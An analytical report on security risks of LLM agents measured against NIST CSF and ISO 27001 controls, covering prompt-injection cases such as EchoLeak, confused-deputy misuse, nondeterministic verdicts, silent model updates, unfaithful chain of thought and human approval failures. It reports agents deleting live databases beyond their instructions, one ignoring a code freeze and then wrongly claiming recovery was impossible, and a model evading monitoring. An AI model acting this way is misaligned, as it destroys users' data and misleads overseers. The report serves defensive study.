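*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity scores for EchoLeak of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft fixed its servers in May 2025, a month before public disclosure, and reported no known attack on customers. EchoLeak shows that such an attack could work in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often criminals try one.

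Reddy and Gujral match the email to SI-10, the control for input validation, and Copilot's retrieval of it to AC-6, the control for least privilege, so the catalogue did cover the subject. But a well-formed email full of polite requests contains nothing for a validator to reject. Their remedies include tagging outside text as non-authoritative, though the model can ignore the tag. They also suggest keeping emails from unknown senders out of answers about internal projects. That would have stopped EchoLeak whatever the model did, but it makes Copilot less useful.

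David C also relies mainly on limits in ordinary code, outside the LLM. He repeats a rule from an online discussion: when an LLM processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A SOC that uses an LLM to sort reported phishing emails could restrict it to returning one of three labels. An attacker might still get an email mislabeled, but couldn't use the model to unlock an account. The same rule makes sense for an LLM that reads logs, since attackers can write text into those too.

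### The same input gives the same output

ISO 27001 includes a control on security testing in development and acceptance (A.8.29). Testers need to run a sample attack only once against an ordinary filtering rule, because the rule gives the same result for the same input, but an LLM may catch the attack in one run and miss it in the next.

Some of this variation is intentional. For each next token, the model calculates a score $z_i$ for every candidate $i$, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula:

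$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of token is. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "malicious" with a score of 2 and "harmless" with a score of 1. The model writes "malicious" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, which should remove chance altogether. But users can't always set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting for users.

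Even at temperature zero, the output can change, because the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. A forum post titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In practice, the order changes mostly with traffic on the provider's servers, which process many customers' requests together in batches, so a customer's output can depend on how busy the service is. The company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying batch size as the main cause in a September 2025 post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

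*GYROval* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. With software that keeps the calculation the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the servers handled about a third less work. Hosted services don't currently guarantee identical outputs.

Rounding matters most when the choice between tokens is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured negligible variation for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. An LLM should therefore give more consistent answers on an obvious attack than on a borderline alert, the kind analysts most want help with.

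In security work, LLM verdicts can change between runs. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts ten times each, with four Claude models, through a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities in AI-written code. On average, 81 percent of a prompt's runs agreed with its most common verdict, and only about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict every time. Some of that variation may come from differences in the code rather than the judging. Longer answers can also conflict. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), two runs of Claude 4.7 disagreed about the guarantees of HTTPS, the encryption used by websites, though both answers had scored at least 9 for quality.

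Agents make the problem worse because each decision affects the next. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers of an automated security-testing product who rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. If an agent makes $L$ decisions, and each has at most a probability $\kappa$ of being repeated in a second run, the probability that two complete runs match is at most $\kappa^L$. With 100 decisions and a $\kappa$ of 0.99, this upper limit is 37 percent. Lowering the temperature until $\kappa$ reaches 0.995 raises the limit to 61 percent. Keeping $\kappa$ at 0.99 but handing 90 of the decisions to ordinary code raises it to 90 percent.

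An LLM can word its output differently between runs and still produce the same result. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct. GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96 percent over three runs in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*.

A team can still test an LLM, but the test measures how often the model gives each verdict. Running each sample alert ten times shows which verdicts are unstable, and the team can send those to a person. It should also store each verdict as the model gives it, because a later run may produce a different one.

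### An authorised account does authorised things

In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held the system's billing file. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts how a user without access to the billing file gave its name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called this a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to misuse its legitimate access by someone who lacks that access.

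The access controls had worked as designed, since the compiler was allowed to write there. The same would be true today of PR.AA-05 in the CSF or A.5.15 in ISO 27001, which govern which account may reach which resource. These provisions work well when an account has a narrow purpose or the person behind it is accountable for what it does.

An LLM agent often has broad access and takes requests from people with less. In a simple case from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, and it answers. In this case, the application can apply a conventional fix by checking the employee's permissions before it runs the query.

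Authorization is harder when the request comes from text the agent reads. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent without specifying that the user had asked only for reading. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of failure as an authorized agent being used in a way that wasn't intended.

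Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, for instance by making a compiler use the caller's permissions when it writes the caller's file. David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable" because no fix makes it reliably identify whose request it is carrying out.

The defences therefore limit what a confused agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* would require every step in a chain of agents to carry cryptographic proof that its authority comes from a person's permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each permission to a purpose and checks each action the LLM proposes before the system executes it. With either measure, the task of summarising the invoice would carry permission only to read, so the payment would fail.

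Neither helps when the misuse falls within the agent's intended purpose. For example, an email can trick an agent that pays invoices into paying a fraudulent one. Separation of duties, an older control, still helps because the agent can't release a payment without a second approval, just as someone with a clerk's stolen password couldn't. It loses much of its value if the second approver is another LLM reading the same email.

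### A fault can be located and patched

Under the CSF, organisations should maintain their software (PR.PS-02), and ISO 27001 has a control for technical vulnerabilities (A.8.8). With ordinary software, an engineer finds and changes the faulty lines, and a reviewer can see that the rest of the program is unchanged.

Microsoft could repair EchoLeak on its servers because much of the attack ran through ordinary software around the model, such as the link filter. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an email, however, comes from its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Nobody can identify which weights are responsible, and each one also contributes to much useful behaviour. Developers can train the model further on examples of the right behaviour, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that such fine-tuning typically changes all the weights, and that fine-tuning in one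 subject can alter answers in others.

Retraining often helps. GPT-6 Astra reached the resistance rates above because OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker. But retraining can also backfire. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may mostly repeat one attack in different words. Before calling a fault in the weights fixed, a team has to test for it again, along with everything else the model does.

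Change management (A.8.32) also depends on someone asking for approval, but a provider can retrain or replace a hosted model, and the customer's staff may never see a change request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could pin. Providers often reassign shorter names to different models; "deepseek-chat", for example, has been available continuously since May 2024, while DeepSeek has put a succession of models behind it.

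None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in the safety documents. Keeping the model version fixed still allows changes around it, such as new hidden instructions from the provider or a new safety filter. One person did the scoring from public information, and a co-author audited the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't show how often providers make silent changes.

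Chauvin and colleagues looked for the changes directly by sending the letter "x" to 189 live model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and comparing the probabilities of the first token returned. They identified 37 likely changes. The rate was a little under one change per service per year for the providers with the most tracking time, and 2.2 for one provider. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 percent of the services they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway return the probabilities it needs. It also picks up changes in hardware or serving software, and it can't show whether the model's work has become worse.

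To find that out, a customer has to test its own tasks. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that monitoring for errors and delays won't reveal a change in behaviour, since the service keeps answering promptly. It recommends running a fixed set of test prompts continuously. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a gate that blocks a new version until it passes the tests. This only works if the customer can stay on the old version until then. If the provider changes the model in place, the tests can detect a problem but can't block the update.

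For such tests, *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the share of requests whose outcome, such as closing or escalating an alert, changes from one version to the next. If a SOC replays 1,000 past alerts and 40 outcomes change, the drift is 0.04. Some of the 40 may be improvements, so an analyst has to read them. The SOC should also run the old version twice, because some outcomes would change even without an update.

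### Logs show why something happened

Under the CSF, organizations should keep log records (PR.PS-04) and investigate incidents to establish their root cause (RS.AN-03). When a fixed rule raises an alert, an investigator can explain it by comparing the log with the rule. For example, the log might show a sign-in at 02:40 from an unfamiliar country, and the rule might list both the hour and the country as grounds for an alert.

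Suppose an LLM had closed that alert as harmless. A full log would contain the prompt, the documents the model retrieved, its answer and any use of tools. The investigator could still only guess whether the model based its decision on the time, the country or a reassuring sentence in an email.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation of the answer but isn't always an accurate one. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. According to other work the paper reviews, these models still disclose what influenced their answers more often than models without reasoning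 training.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments used fairly small models, with up to 8 billion weights. The objection matters for theories of how models reason, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because an otherwise honest account that leaves out an attacker's email still omits the cause. *Lie to Me* (2026) draws on earlier work that makes a similar distinction, noting that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

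The newest models may be getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. Most of this evidence comes from tests that asked for evasion, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall. The company still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

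*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. It translates the computation in each layer of the model into words and uses a classifier trained to spot where the written reasoning departs from that computation. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't normally have.

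Sometimes the customer doesn't even have an ordinary log of an attack. In ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, an email with hidden instructions made the agent send private data from a connected Gmail inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the customer's monitoring of its computers and browsers could miss the request entirely because it left from OpenAI's servers.

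David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right. With a complete record, the investigator can also test whether a suspicious email changed the model's verdict, instead of relying on an explanation, by running the model several times with and without the email in the recorded input. This works only while the same version of the model is available.

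## What goes wrong when an LLM carries out an automated process?

Many companies automate at least part of granting an employee access to a system. In a scripted version, the employee picks a system and a role from a menu. The script finds the employee's manager in the personnel directory, sends the manager a message with two buttons, and waits. If the manager clicks "approve", the script adds the employee to the group that has the permission and writes a log entry. If the directory lists no manager, the script stops with an error, and someone in IT finishes the job by hand.

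An LLM agent can handle requests that the script could not. An employee might write, "I'm covering for Dana until March and need whatever she used for the quarter-end figures." The agent can look up Dana's permissions, work out which ones concern those figures, find out who has to approve them, and make the change. But each step involves a judgement, and a missing fact no longer necessarily stops the process. For example, if the directory lists two Danas, the agent may pick one and carry on.

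### What the usual safeguards catch

Least privilege (PR.AA-05 in the CSF) limits the damage a mistake can do. If the agent's account can't change the administrators' group, the agent can't create an administrator by misreading a request. But an agent that grants access needs permission to grant it, so a wrong grant can still be within its permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents can respect their permissions and still go beyond the task. It adds that agents are designed to try another route after a user denies a request.

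An agent may also find privileges nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment, ran into a problem with a credential, and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the hosting provider, Railway, gave every token full authority. A properly limited token would have prevented the deletion, but Crane says Railway didn't offer one. PocketOS could still have kept the token out of the agent's reach.

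Segregation of duties (A.5.3 in ISO 27001) catches the agent's errors only if the manager gets the facts from somewhere other than the agent. Suppose the agent chooses a role that can release payments but describes it to the manager as "read access to the finance reports". The manager approves the request based on that description, and the employee gets a role that can release payments. Using ordinary code to build the message from the change itself would avoid this.

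*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that when the checker is another LLM, a false claim from an earlier screening step can change the checker's verdict, even if the checker can inspect the evidence. Telling the checker to ignore earlier claims is an imperfect fix, because suppressing their influence can also remove helpful corrections.

Change approval (A.8.32, or BAI06 in COBIT) works differently for scripts and agents. A person who approves a script that edits firewall rules has in effect approved all its edits, because the code determines them. When a person approves an agent, they haven't seen the rules it will write later. The company can have a person approve each rule, which takes time, or use ordinary code to limit what the agent can do. For example, the code could let the agent open a connection between two internal servers but never one to the internet.

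Testing before release (A.8.29) finds the requests that an agent regularly gets wrong, but is less good at finding rare errors. An agent that errs on 1 percent of requests has about a 5 percent chance of handling 300 of them without a mistake, so a team needs roughly 300 faultless tests to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. The same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000. Either result applies only to requests like those tested, but employees can write anything they like.

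### False statements that pass every check

A false but plausible statement can get past all four safeguards. Suppose the agent can't find an approval for Dana's stand-in and writes "approved by the finance director, 14 November" in the ticket. The entry has the name and date the form requires, so an ordinary script reads the ticket and grants the access. Similarly, in a firewall change, the agent could enter a valid address range that belongs to someone other than the supplier who needs the connection. Format checks only test whether a value could be right, which is usually enough for a script that copies values from a database but not for a model that can make them up.

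The error can then spread. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that when companies put agents into business processes, a wrong judgement may become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. At the next access review, the reviewer may treat the false ticket as evidence that the employee should keep the permission.

The most reliable remedy is to stop the model from supplying the fact. The ticket can require the number of an approval record, and ordinary code can reject the request if no such record exists. This works for approvals, addresses and account names, which another system stores, but not for a free-text justification such as "needed for the quarter-end figures".

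Models differ widely in how often they fill a gap with a guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, asks them factual questions and calculates

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate and defines it on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

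A rate of 59 percent means that the model guessed wrongly on 59 percent of the questions it didn't get right, not on 59 percent of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11 percent of the rest, or about 5 questions in every 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, at 79 percent, but it also gave more wrong answers. Its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.

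*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test measures what a model can recall and whether it recognises gaps in its knowledge. An agent that grants access can look most things up, so the guessing rate is not its error rate. The rate is more relevant when a lookup returns nothing, though a model that guesses at trivia may still be more careful with a missing approval. A company can check this by deleting approvals from some test requests and counting how often the agent invents one.

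### Twenty steps at 99 percent

If a process has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the probability that a whole run is correct is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

Of 1,000 runs, about 182 contain at least one error. If a reviewer checks every run and catches 80 percent of the faulty ones, about 36 still get through. If each step were 99.9 percent reliable, only about 20 runs would be faulty, and the reviewer would miss about 4.

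The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, but this is often false. An agent that picks the wrong Dana at step 2 will look up the wrong permissions at step 3 and may ask the wrong manager at step 5. With the same average reliability per step, as many as 99 percent of runs could be correct if errors always occurred together in the same runs, but only 80 percent would be correct if no run had more than one error. The 82 percent figure is therefore close to the worst case for the number of faulty runs.

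However, linked errors make the review harder because when every step follows from the wrong Dana, the reviewer has no contradiction to notice. The calculation also applies the same 80 percent catch rate to every faulty run, although a mistake plausible enough for the model to make may also look plausible to a person. Errors can also cluster across runs. An outdated policy document could put the same mistake into hundreds of runs in a single week, so the 182 is a long-run average and not a forecast for the next 1,000 runs.

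### How many errors does a human reviewer catch?

The 80 percent in that calculation was generous. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor report.csv, a file it had filled with raw invoice data several steps earlier. The user had allowed both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

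The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different approval screen.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
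| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the final screen was better than the one before it, since the 95 percent interval ranges from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so trained staff might do better. But half the requests were unsafe and a session lasted about 20 minutes, whereas someone who approves requests all day and rarely sees a bad one has much less reason to stay alert.

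Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But according to Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's comparison of manual and automated review caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

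At these rates, the reviewer would let through about 44 of the 182 faulty runs with the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 100 with the short description, and 157 at the testers' catch rate. Volunteers who saw the best screen also rejected 14 percent of legitimate requests, which would mean rejecting about 116 of the 818 correct runs. These comparisons are rough because spotting a dangerous command is different from spotting a wrongly granted permission.

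An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the result. A classifier that detects dangerous commands may not detect an invented approval date, because granting access is an ordinary command.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts may not show what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't reveal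 what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains.

Careful code review also doesn't guarantee careful review of an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents or risky practices did so more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative, and it can't explain this difference. Heavier users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

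Even experts who look closely may accept a wrong answer from a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias, which it defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

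*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the exact figures won't carry over to an IT department, but the direction of the effect probably will. The paper also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help. A manager who would have to search three systems to check an access request is in much the same position.

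People seem to do better when they review fewer and larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users, who approve nearly every individual prompt, reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. They may not be rejecting the right ones, and an agent can depart from an approved plan. Still, a company whose reviewers have limited attention would do better to have them check the plan and any irreversible step than all 20 steps.

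### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

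The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack notes that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Such a misleading answer is especially harmful right after a deletion, because someone who believes the data is gone may stop looking for a way to restore it.

The freeze failed because it existed only as text that the model read. In ordinary change management, an administrator enforces a freeze by withdrawing write access to the live system, so nobody can make the change. ISO 27001 also has a control for separating development, test and production environments (A.8.31). If Replit's agent had worked on a copy of the database, with no credentials for the original, it couldn't have deleted the original, whatever the model produced.

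In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a similar case from his own work. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed his systems with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the setup that already ran his course platform, but he added it to that setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

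1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as absent and began to create duplicates.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent put the old file in place of the current one, which he didn't notice.
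4. The agent wrote that it would run "terraform destroy", because removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it proceed.

The old state file listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database about 24 hours later. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

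Human review worked at step 2, where Grigorev checked the list of resources himself, but failed at step 4, where he relied on the agent's explanation. The explanation would have been sound if the state file had listed only the duplicates. As Fortune (2026) reports, a small setup mistake on the new laptop led to the deletion, but the mistake had done little harm until the agent swapped the files and ran the command.

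Properly applied change approval would probably have prevented this deletion. Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, and the live database would have been on that list. But Grigorev says the command ran with automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the list first. Even if he had approved the wrong list, separate cloud accounts for the two sites or deletion protection on the database would have given him another chance to prevent the deletion. Backups stored elsewhere would have shortened the outage. The CSF and ISO 27001 already cover these controls in general terms, so neither deletion is good evidence that they lack one.

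Both cases show how an agent can make an existing control easier to skip. Lemkin's freeze looked like a control because he could type it and the agent could acknowledge it. Grigorev's agent gave him a fluent reason for the command instead of a list of what it would delete. He has since turned on deletion protection, stored separate backups and set up a daily test that restores them. He also now reads every Terraform plan and types the commands himself instead of letting agents run them, so he gives up much of the automation he was using the agent for.

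## Does an LLM analyse live events in time, and treat like cases alike?

An LLM can do harm without changing anything on a system. If it only reads alerts and labels them, a late or uneven verdict can still let an attack through. McIntosh and colleagues took the demand for timely and unbiased responses from the draft AI Act, but didn't say how to test it. It covers three properties that a SOC can measure:

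- Delay is the time from an event to its verdict.
- Consistency is how often the same event gets the same verdict when the model reads it again.
- Equal treatment means that an irrelevant detail, such as an employee's surname, changes neither the verdict nor the delay.

Neither CSF 2.0 nor ISO 27001 specifically calls for measuring any of these three properties. The CSF's monitoring and triage outcomes set no time limit, and DE.AE-08 assumes that criteria are applied evenly. ISO 27001 requires an organisation to decide what it will measure (clause 9.1). A company could choose all three properties, but it could also pass its audit by measuring other things, such as how many employees have finished their security training.

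### How long an answer takes

A model reads its input largely in parallel but writes one token at a time. A rough estimate of the response time is

$$T = t_{\text{wait}} + \frac{n_{\text{in}}}{r_{\text{in}}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{r_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the time in the queue, $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, and $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are the reading and writing speeds. Suppose an alert and its context come to 3,000 tokens, and the model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100. Reading takes 0.3 seconds and a 100-token verdict takes 1 second. Writing 1,400 tokens of reasoning first adds 14 seconds. Providers usually charge more for written tokens than for read ones, so the reasoning also makes up much of the bill. An agent repeats the cycle after every search of the logs, with a longer record to read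 each time.

Using more tokens doesn't reliably produce a better verdict. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the same 1,247 alerts in five different workflows. The workflow that used the fewest tokens (5,075 per alert) had the best overall score, and the one that used the most (33,438) had the worst.

Measured analysis times vary widely with the task. *VX-One* (2026) describes a small decision model that judges single network events. *Think Fast* (2025) added an LLM to intrusion detection on a gateway for connected devices. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) timed two Gemini models triaging alerts in a simulated company. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) uses several LLM calls to examine the functions of a program file for signs of malware. In *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025),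 a reasoning model reconstructs an attack from a computer's logs.

| Study | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *VX-One* | Judge one network event | About 1 ms |
| *Think Fast* | Detect an intrusion, with LLM | Up to 1.5 s |
| Canale | Triage one alert | 0.9 s (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), 6.1 s (Gemini 4) |
| *Quantifiable Uncertainty* | Examine one program file | About 42 s, 31.5 s of it for the LLM |
| *From Alerts to Intelligence* | Final investigation step on one dataset | 90 s |

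According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a busy SOC has under 10 seconds to turn a raw detection into a prompt for an analyst. Both Gemini models meet that limit, but the two slower systems don't. The paper's own figure of 2.31 seconds comes from timing an alert engine, not an LLM. The engine waits for 25 events, which take 2.4 seconds to arrive at the test's rate of 10 events a second.

Whether a few seconds of model time matter depends on how long the rest of the response takes. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment based on the model's verdicts stopped attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, against 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Six seconds of model time is minor compared with that difference. But the automatic process contained only 17 attacks, against 32 with human review, so the faster process wasn't clearly better.

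### Why cheap filters come first

Canale's simulated company has 200 people and produces about 422,500 events a day. Ordinary rules and statistical detectors, which take only microseconds per event, reduce these to 4,732 signals. Software then combines related signals into 85 alerts for the LLM, equal to 0.02 percent of the number of events.

Without the filters, if the time and price per item stayed the same, Flash-Lite would cost about $340 a day and need more than four channels running around the clock, each handling one alert at a time. Gemini 4 would need about 30 channels and $3,800 a day. With the filters, the model costs between 7 and 77 cents a day.

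However, the model can't assess an attack that the filters discard. In Canale's test of a complete system, the detectors raised alerts on 127 of 209 attacks, so the other 82 never reached the LLM. A company that reports only how well the model handles alerts will leave out these missed attacks.

Replacing a hosted model with a smaller local one can cut the delay, but not necessarily the cost. In the same simulation, a local model with 4 billion weights answered in 0.26 to 0.66 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for Gemini 4 in the complete system. Reserving a graphics processor for the local model cost about $190 over two days, while the calls to Gemini cost about $2. The local model would make more financial sense for a company with many more alerts.

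### When alerts arrive faster than verdicts

Suppose a larger SOC receives 6,000 alerts an hour and the LLM takes 15 seconds on each. That is 90,000 seconds of work per hour. One worker provides 3,600 seconds, so the SOC needs

$$\frac{6{,}000 \times 15}{3{,}600} = 25$$

workers, all of them busy all the time. With exactly 25, any chance cluster of alerts creates a queue that the system has no spare capacity to clear, so the SOC runs 30.

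Then 30,000 alerts arrive in one hour. Thirty workers can process 7,200, which leaves 22,800 waiting. If the system handles alerts in order of arrival, the newest one waits 3 hours and 10 minutes. New alerts keep arriving at the usual 6,000 an hour, so the workers reduce the backlog by only 1,200 an hour and take 19 hours to clear it.

An attacker could cause such a burst by setting off many minor alerts and hiding the real intrusion among them. They could also slow the processing of each alert. If long or confusing text in the logs raised the average processing time from 15 to 30 seconds, the 30 workers could handle only 3,600 alerts an hour, and even the ordinary load would overwhelm them.

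Canale tested three responses to overload on the ordinary detectors, but not on the LLM. Queueing everything lost no attacks but put the system hours or days behind. Dropping the excess kept the delay to about a minute but lost attacks. Discarding one low-value group of logs, 14 percent of all events, preserved detection but couldn't limit the delay once the remaining load exceeded capacity.

NIST's advice not to handle incidents in order of arrival helps only if something other than the LLM sets the order, because an alert still waiting for the model has no verdict to rank it by. In the system Canale recommends, a risk score that takes little compute sends the most dangerous alerts straight to analysts, so 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached a person whatever the model's verdict. Limiting the text and reasoning allowed per alert also helps, provided that alerts over the limit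 go to a person instead of being closed. The SOC should test these measures with a deliberate burst of alerts and record how long the slowest 1 percent of verdicts take, since an average over a quiet month would hide a three-hour wait.

### Does the same event get the same verdict twice?

Rounding, server load and random sampling can all change an LLM's output, but how often they change a security verdict depends heavily on the task.

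When a model makes a short decision on fixed evidence, its verdicts can be highly consistent between runs. Canale ran Flash-Lite twice on 169 alerts at temperature zero, and each alert got the same verdict both times, though Gemini 4 with reasoning was not fully repeatable. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) tested five models twice on whether each of thousands of domain names needed an alert. Depending on the model, the two answers differed for 0.4 to 6.1 percent of inputs, also at temperature zero. At those rates, a system handling 6,000 alerts an hour would give 24 to 366 of them a different verdict on a second reading.

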